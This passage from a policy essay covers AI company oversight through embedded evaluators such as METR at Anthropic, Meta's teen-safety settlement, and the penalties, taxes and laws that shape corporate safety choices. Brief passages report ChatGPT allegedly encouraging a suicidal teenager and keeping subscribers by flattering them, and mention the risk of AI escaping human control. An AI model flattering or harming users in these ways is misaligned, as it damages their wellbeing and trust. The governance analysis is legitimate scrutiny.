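The terms in the table come partly from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will also work at OpenAI to look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. The fourth organization, Goodfire, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI can ask any of the four to delay publication.

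OpenAI's version falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI responded that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

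According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz is glad the program exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

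Under OpenAI's terms, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the foundation's board. This could matter more than the public reports, because the committee can stop a release and would, for once, get the information without it passing through the chief executive.

### What METR could and couldn't publish

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, but the two reports it published on November 5 are a small test of whether an embedded evaluator can publish something unwelcome. In August, Anthropic published its own assessment of the risks from AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But it also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early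 warning threshold, a statement that a company with full editorial control might well have cut.

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Ajeya Cotra had warned about this before the reports came out, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She explained that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict depends heavily on judgment, and safety standards can't be built on judgments that nobody else can examine.

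A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for METR's full report. On December 4 the company refused, saying that the missing material could speed up other AI developers. Writing on Anthropic's behalf, White (2026) accepted in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne (2026) added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

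Byrne has a good point about confidentiality. The risk of helping competitors is a reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a legislature that agrees to keep it secret. Anthropic may be worried about leaks, but it still decides alone who can review its own checker's work.

### The comparison with Enron's auditor

Dave Karpf thinks the arrangement is likely to fail. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks, but Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without government enforcement, he expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

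His argument is about pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn as much, the money will probably come from people with an interest in the company. If they earn a fifth of that while doing similar work at the next desk, they will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, and few people want to antagonize a future employer. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

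The Enron comparison helps Karpf less than it seems to. American law already required listed companies such as Enron to have independent audits. Enron's auditor, Andersen, failed anyway, probably in part because Enron chose it and paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of that for consulting and other non-audit work. A legal requirement isn't enough if the company picks and pays its own monitor. Bank supervisors are different because they work for the state.

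The companies have answered parts of the objection. Transluce is accepting computing power and equipment from OpenAI for the pilot, but no money. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which should slow the movement of staff between evaluators and AI companies. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate. METR's finding about the warning threshold also suggests that it isn't simply telling Anthropic what it wants to hear, although this is only one mildly unwelcome finding from the arrangement's first month.

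None of this gives the evaluators a right to stay. Anthropic could end METR's work there at any time, and METR could respond only by making that public. As with poor safety ratings, the publicity would hurt Anthropic much more than it would hurt xAI. Anthropic seems to agree that the present arrangement isn't good enough. When it announced that it was paying the consulting firm Accenture to be another of its evaluators, it said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

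## Laws, penalties and taxes that would change the incentives

No law requires Anthropic to give METR or any other evaluator access. People who think incentives decide how companies behave usually want outside pressure that neither a chief executive nor a board can remove.

People who favor the incentive explanation argue that if any plausible chief executive would have kept a harmful feature, firing the one who kept it achieves nothing. They conclude that laws, penalties or taxes have to make keeping such a feature less profitable.

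The case for changing the law doesn't depend on such a strong premise. In the opening section's example, investors backed twenty candidates who were each willing to give up less than $100 million for safety. If their limits are evenly spread, only four would pay for an $80 million fix. If a new penalty lowers the net cost of the fix to $40 million, twelve would. The law changes eight decisions without better leaders. The leaders still differ, and the eight least willing still refuse.

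### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard approach to deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In its simplest form, a company that cares only about money will avoid a harmful practice if the chance of a penalty (p) times its size (F) is more than the practice earns (G):

p × F > G

Meta's handling of like counts shows how demanding this condition is. In January 2020, Meta experimented with hiding the counts after research linked getting fewer likes to worse mental health in some teenagers, particularly girls. State attorneys general later alleged that Meta estimated the change would cost 1% of its ad revenue and then declined to make it the default, according to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*. Meta has long said the results were inconclusive.

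Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, nearly all from ads, so 1% is about $2 billion a year. The table shows how large a penalty would have to be to cancel a gain of that size.

| Chance of a penalty | Penalty needed to cancel one year's gain | Penalty needed to cancel six years' gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| 50% | $4 billion | $24 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $120 billion |

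The last column matters because Meta didn't settle with the states until more than six years after the experiment. The column overstates the gain because Meta was smaller in 2020. If the 1% estimate included adults, hiding the counts only for teenagers would also have cost less. But whatever the figures, a penalty that comes late or rarely has to be many times larger than a year's gain to deter a company.

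### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland over harm to teenagers, seeking roughly $200 billion. Less than ten days later, Meta settled with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories without admitting wrongdoing.

Meta's settlement guarantees the states $12.1 billion over ten years, and they will get about $5 billion more if Meta's competitors accept comparable duties (Gioino, 2026, *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*). The guaranteed money comes to about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of the 2025 revenue reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026). At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Meta takes in $1.2 billion in less than two days.

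European law allows much larger penalties. PPC Land (2026) notes that Meta could owe up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue if the European Commission confirms its preliminary finding that the company failed to keep children under 13 off its apps. On 2025 revenue, that would be about $12 billion, equal to the total the American states are guaranteed over a decade.

Settling was still a good bargain for Meta if it thought it might lose badly. A 6% chance of losing $200 billion has about the same expected cost as paying $12.1 billion for certain. Meta had warned in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that unlikely or even impossible.

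The guaranteed payments give Meta little reason to make its products safer from now on, because it owes the same amount whether teenagers spend one hour a day on Instagram or five. They may deter other companies, or deter Meta from new violations. But Meta's treatment of teenagers will change mainly because a court can now enforce new rules for users under 18:

- Teenagers get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and only a parent can raise the limit. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count.
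- Meta blocks most features from midnight to 6 a.m. and stops nearly all push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.
- It mutes most notifications during school hours.
- It hides like counts by default and blocks filters that imitate cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup.
- It prompts teenagers to stop after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again after 60 and 90 minutes in a day.
- Teenagers can turn off autoplay and choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow.
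- Meta must estimate or check users' ages and meet accuracy targets.

The limit on late notifications is nearly the same as the hypothetical fix that opened the first section. Defaults strongly affect how many people use such features. George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on Instagram's teen well-being team, testified that only 0.165% of teenagers turned on reminders to take a break when they had to opt in.

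Meta's reversal on like counts supports the incentive account, because Mark Zuckerberg ran the company and had voting control both when it declined to hide them by default and when it agreed to. Besides the lawsuit, the prospect of a ban had also changed, and that is an incentive too. Platformer reported that nearly six in ten Americans supported banning children under 16 from social media and that at least ten countries had passed or introduced bans.

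The settlement doesn't cover some important features. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, said that it doesn't address infinite scroll (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). A company can also install every required feature without reducing harm much. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified for the states, wants someone independent to measure how much harm young people still experience.

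An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and data, and will report to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. The public will see only summaries of the auditor's findings, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Parents can't sue Meta for breaking the agreement, although they can still sue over harm to their own children.

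### Why the settlement involves TikTok and YouTube

If only one company limits teenagers' use, it may lose them to other apps. Meta makes this argument in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). The browser experiment described earlier gives it some support, since people who saw fewer toxic posts on three platforms spent more time elsewhere. The table gives invented figures for what Meta and one competitor might earn from teenagers in a year.

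| | Competitor has no limits | Competitor has limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta has no limits | $100m each | Meta $120m, competitor $70m |
| Meta has limits | Meta $70m, competitor $120m | $90m each |

Limits cost Meta $30 million whether or not its competitor adopts them. But if a rule binds both companies, each loses only $10 million compared with neither having limits, because teenagers have fewer places to go.

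Platformer calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by refusing to cooperate even though both would be better off cooperating. With these figures, that is true only if the companies also expect legal costs. On ad revenue alone, both do better when neither has limits. If each also expects to lose $15 million to lawsuits for having no limits, both would do better if they both had limits ($90 million) than if neither did ($85 million), but neither would adopt them alone.

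The settlement deals with this by tying Meta's duties to those of Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Each company can meet the condition by settling with the states, coming under a law with equivalent duties, or voluntarily adopting the limits and having an independent auditor certify them. If all three do, Meta will reduce the daily limit to one hour per app, extend the overnight block to nine hours, and keep both measures for ten years instead of five.

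Meta owes the extra $5 billion only if competitors with annual profits above $10 billion pay the states at least as much as Meta's extra payments.

Under the clause, Meta pays the states more when its competitors do what it wants, which gives the states a reason to pursue those companies. Joseph McNally, a lawyer who discussed the settlement with the Daily Journal, called the clause "strategic" because Meta wants to avoid a business disadvantage. The extra payments come to about $500 million a year, which could easily be less than Meta would lose if teenagers moved to TikTok.

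Critics say Meta is using its teen safety settlement to constrain its competitors. Rossini describes part of the penalty as a "recruitment device" in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026). Techdirt objects in *Meta Just Paid Nearly $17 Billion* (2026) that Meta gets to write the child safety rules for every other platform. Keller calls the extra payment a bounty in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (2026) and has found no precedent for it.

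They are right about Meta's motive, but that is a weak reason to exempt TikTok and YouTube. A limit on overnight use protects teenagers' sleep equally well whatever Meta's reasons for wanting it. TikTok and YouTube use many of the same techniques as Meta to keep teenagers watching, and the Los Angeles jury found YouTube negligent too.

The effect on new companies is a more serious worry. If a new app grows popular with teenagers and doesn't have equivalent limits, Meta's stricter duties lapse, which gives the states a reason to act against the app. A participant in a Tech Policy Press discussion feared that this would keep platforms that aren't built on engagement out of the market. But the clause applies only to apps with at least 5 million American teenage users who average at least 30 minutes a day, so a start-up could grow quite large before the clause affected it.

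The clause also exempts apps that are mainly AI chatbots. A teenager who reaches Instagram's limit could therefore spend the rest of the evening talking to a chatbot, and Meta's stricter duties would stay in force.

### Where the settlement stands in December 2026

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement within hours of its filing on August 26, according to Michigan Public (2026), and it took effect the next day. Meta must introduce the prompts and the chronological feed by late December, and make most other changes for teenagers by late February 2027. Keller wrote in November that the agreement might still lead to major litigation over free speech.

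Three states did not join the settlement. Texas settled separately for $1 billion, and Florida was still suing in November. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay that state $25 billion after a jury found it had misled users about data privacy, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). That case grew out of the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that used Facebook users' data. If the order is upheld, New Mexico will receive about twice what the other 47 states were guaranteed in the settlement over teenagers' safety.

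This makes penalties look unpredictable, which makes them less useful as a guide to behavior. In 2020, Meta's lawyers could not have told an Instagram product team whether a particular feature would eventually cost the company nothing, $12 billion, or more.

TikTok settled with Alabama in September and will pay the state $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. Keller considers TikTok's product commitments "pretty weak" compared with Meta's. The deal alone can't trigger Meta's extra payments, because Snap and YouTube would also have to accept equivalent duties.

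### What the other tools change

Governments have other ways to influence how companies choose between safety and revenue. Some change what the company gains or loses, and others target the people in charge.

| Tool | What it changes | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax on digital ads | Lowers the gain from extra engagement | Treats harmless and harmful ads alike |
| Product liability | Makes companies pay for harm they cause | Slow, and limited by what the company can pay |
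| Disclosure and audit laws | Make it likelier that someone notices a risk | Small fines |
| Voluntary accord | Gets competitors to act together | No legal penalty for breaking it |
| Personal liability | Makes leaders share in the losses | Can reward leaders for not knowing |
| Whistleblower protection | Makes hidden harm likelier to come out | Employees may still fear for their careers |
| Fitness tests | Change who gets the job | Officials have to judge character |

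In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson propose a 50% tax on a company's digital ad revenue above $500 million a year. They want to make other business models more attractive and give smaller companies a better chance to compete. The model by Acemoglu and colleagues discussed earlier, in which ads mislead naive users, gives one reason for such a tax.

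With a tax at rate t, the cost of the safer choice becomes:

C = (1 − t) × G − p × F

In the opening section's example, one fix lost the company $500 million in ad revenue, but no leader could give up more than $300 million and stay in charge. If that revenue would have been taxed at 50%, the fix would cost the company only $250 million, which a sufficiently willing leader could accept. But the tax would also leave the company with less money, so its leaders might have less discretion.

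A tax on ad revenue doesn't require anyone to prove harm or judge what people post. But it can't make safety profitable by itself, since a company that keeps half the revenue from a harmful feature still earns more than it would by removing the feature. It also wouldn't address harm that doesn't depend on ads. OpenAI would owe up to $1.25 billion a year on ad revenue of $3 billion, but nothing on subscriptions that people keep because ChatGPT flatters them.

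Product liability is more closely tied to harm. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son and that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing into a week to release a model before Google's. OpenAI denied responsibility. It now faces more than a dozen private suits, and eight state attorneys general sued it in October 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The attorneys general say OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't, while OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young people.

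If the plaintiffs win, an AI company that cuts testing short will have to expect to pay more in damages the more people it hurts. Lawsuits also bring out internal documents. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls* said these can show how companies "define acceptable trade-offs between safety, engagement, and revenue." But companies often settle before much evidence comes out at trial. Snap settled in November, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*, and Rossini regrets that the Oakland settlement left part of the evidence hidden.

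Liability works badly for rare disasters, because a company that would go bankrupt before paying the full damages can save money by skipping a worthwhile fix. A larger legal penalty wouldn't change that calculation, because the company couldn't pay it. Compulsory insurance might change it if insurers charged careless companies more, but they would have to price a kind of disaster that has never happened.

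### Disclosure laws and the White House accord

Three states have passed laws that make the largest AI developers reveal more about safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for such reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois' SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028.

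The fines are tiny for companies this large. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and OpenAI took in that much about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Even if every violation were detected, a $1 million fine would deter only those that saved the company less than that.

These laws probably work more through how other people use the information. A customer can compare frameworks, an employee can point out that the company is ignoring its own, and a plaintiff can use a reported incident in court. California can also fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so a safety promise is no longer purely voluntary once published. But the company can still change the framework if it publishes its reasons, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause training. The law may also encourage developers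 to promise less.

Companies can send embedded evaluators away, but the audits that Illinois law requires will continue even if a new chief executive dislikes them. These audits could still fail as Enron's did if the developer chooses and pays a friendly auditor.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, relies on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

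An agreement like this can reduce the fear of acting alone, because several of the strongest competitors take on the same costs at once. But each company still gains if it does the minimum while the others do more, and the accord sets no fine for that. The companies may comply to stay on good terms with the government, which can harm them in other ways. However, the government sometimes uses that power to demand fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

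### Rules aimed at the people in charge

A fine on a company may hardly affect the person who made the decision. A hired chief executive who owns 0.1% of the company bears $1 million of a $1 billion fine, and may have earned more than that in bonuses from the growth that led to the fine. Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta, so he bears a much larger share of its penalties. But because he also receives the same share of its gains, a fine that is too small to deter the company is also too small to deter him.

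Personal liability can change executives' incentives by adding a loss that shareholders don't share. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a company warehouse. He was responsible under food safety law because he had the authority to prevent the problem and hadn't done so. His fine was only $250, but a company can't take on a criminal conviction for its president. Britain's Online Safety Act also allows prosecutors to charge senior managers of online platforms in limited circumstances, such as when a company withholds information from the regulator.

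In the opening rule, a personal penalty raises W, what a leader is willing to give up for safety, even if the leader's character stays the same. A leader who would refuse a $100 million safety fix to protect profit might approve it to avoid prison.

If prosecutors must prove that a chief executive knew about a harm, the executive has a reason to avoid knowing, and the safest course is to cancel research that might reveal it. The standard in Park's case gives leaders a better incentive because liability depends on whether they had the power to prevent the harm. But it can also punish people for problems they had no realistic chance of noticing, and talented people may then avoid the job or make a product useless out of caution.

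Whistleblower protection makes harm harder to hide, which raises the chance of a penalty. In the like-count example, raising that chance from 10% to 50% would cut the penalty needed to cancel one year's gain from $20 billion to $4 billion. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Other laws also offer rewards for reporting. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. The right not to be fired may be worth less than such a reward to an AI company employee with millions in stock.

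A fitness test is the tool that gives the most weight to character. In Britain, a bank's most senior managers need regulators' approval before they start, and the regulators consider their honesty and competence. A similar rule for frontier AI companies would let officials reject a candidate with a record of misleading a board.

Such a test would be difficult to apply fairly. No court has settled whether Altman misled his board, so an official would have to decide, perhaps while his company was negotiating a military contract with the same government. A test limited to proven misconduct would be harder to abuse, but it would let most doubtful candidates through.

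### Whether fines become a cost of doing business

Cobb (2026), in *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement*, asks whether the deal will prompt change or is just a cost of doing business. Rossini estimates the full amount at about 1% of Meta's expected revenue over the decade, which a company could treat as a modest cost of keeping its business model.

Penalties can work even when companies treat them as a cost. If companies had to pay for all the harm they did, they would remove every feature that did more damage than it earned, even if their leaders' values stayed the same. The incentive is too weak when the expected penalty is much smaller than the harm. Meta's internal estimates for scam ads, described earlier, fit that pattern.

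Lawmakers can raise the penalty, make companies more likely to have to pay it, or order a change directly. The Oakland settlement orders a change, so Meta can't just pay a penalty and keep sending notifications at midnight. If it keeps sending them, the states can return to court.

The threat of a lawsuit can also lead a company to spend money on looking careful. Volichenko testified that when he raised the low use of safety features, his manager told him not to worry, because the team existed partly to protect Meta against coming lawsuits. A company facing lawsuits wants evidence that it tried, which may cost less to produce than a feature that works. Penalties based on measured harm would discourage this more than penalties based on effort, but only if someone other than the company measures the harm.

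### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

Large companies can shape rules to suit themselves. Meta used its announcement of the settlement to call for laws requiring app stores to verify users' ages, which would shift some of the work and blame to Apple and Google. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) lists criticisms of the settlement, including that it amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation." Expensive audits can also protect established companies, because small competitors may be unable to afford them.

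Size thresholds help with the last problem. New York's law, for example, covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Large companies will still try to influence the details of the rules, but without rules they decide everything themselves.

Officials respond to incentives too. Techdirt argues that state attorneys general have a long history of pursuing technology companies for headlines. The recent settlements add a financial motive. The 51 jurisdictions in Meta's deal will get an average of about $235 million each, and up to $333 million if competitors agree to similar terms. Alabama's payment from TikTok will more than double if enough other attorneys general settle, which gives its attorney general a reason to recommend the TikTok deal to other states even if its protections are weak.

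Elections and courts provide some check on this. Florida's attorney general refused to join the Meta deal and accused the others of settling for "peanuts," while New Mexico's told Fortune (2026) that the terms were weaker than his own state's. But Keller points out that the settlements will affect the access to information of people, including children, who had no real chance to challenge them. A legislature would at least have had to debate the rules in public. Congress could have taken this up years ago, and its failure to act is one reason the attorneys general have so much influence.

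### Whether safety duties restrict lawful speech

Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta’s $17 Billion Deal*, objects that the settlement requires Meta to reduce teenagers' exposure to a broad range of content, including gambling and "risky stunts." Rules about drugs and eating disorders could also hide material that helps people recover. In 2025 a federal appeals court temporarily blocked a California law on like counts that resembled one of the settlement's terms. Kosseff thinks the states used the threat of enormous penalties to obtain restrictions that the Constitution wouldn't let them impose.

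The age checks also affect adults, because Meta can't identify teenagers without checking everyone. *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* (Greene, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says the agreement is bad for all internet users. The group warns that companies will collect more personal information, which hackers could steal and governments could demand. The settlement requires Meta to delete data it collects only to check ages once it no longer needs it, but deleting the data later doesn't help someone who wants to stay anonymous.

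Weiland (2026) replies in *No, the Meta Settlement Isn't a First Amendment Problem* that technology companies have used free speech arguments for decades to defeat ordinary consumer protection laws. If every design choice on a platform counts as speech, governments can do very little about products that harm people. Meta also had lawyers who could have fought the case, but it chose to settle.

That answers the objection better for Meta than for its users, who didn't agree to anything. The answer is also more convincing for some duties than others. A rule against sending notifications at two in the morning applies equally to a political argument and a photo of a cat, and a teenager can read both the next day. A duty to reduce exposure to a subject requires someone to decide which posts are too dangerous, and a company facing large penalties will probably remove too many. The advertising tax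 avoids that decision, but it does nothing about the posts or features that cause the most harm.
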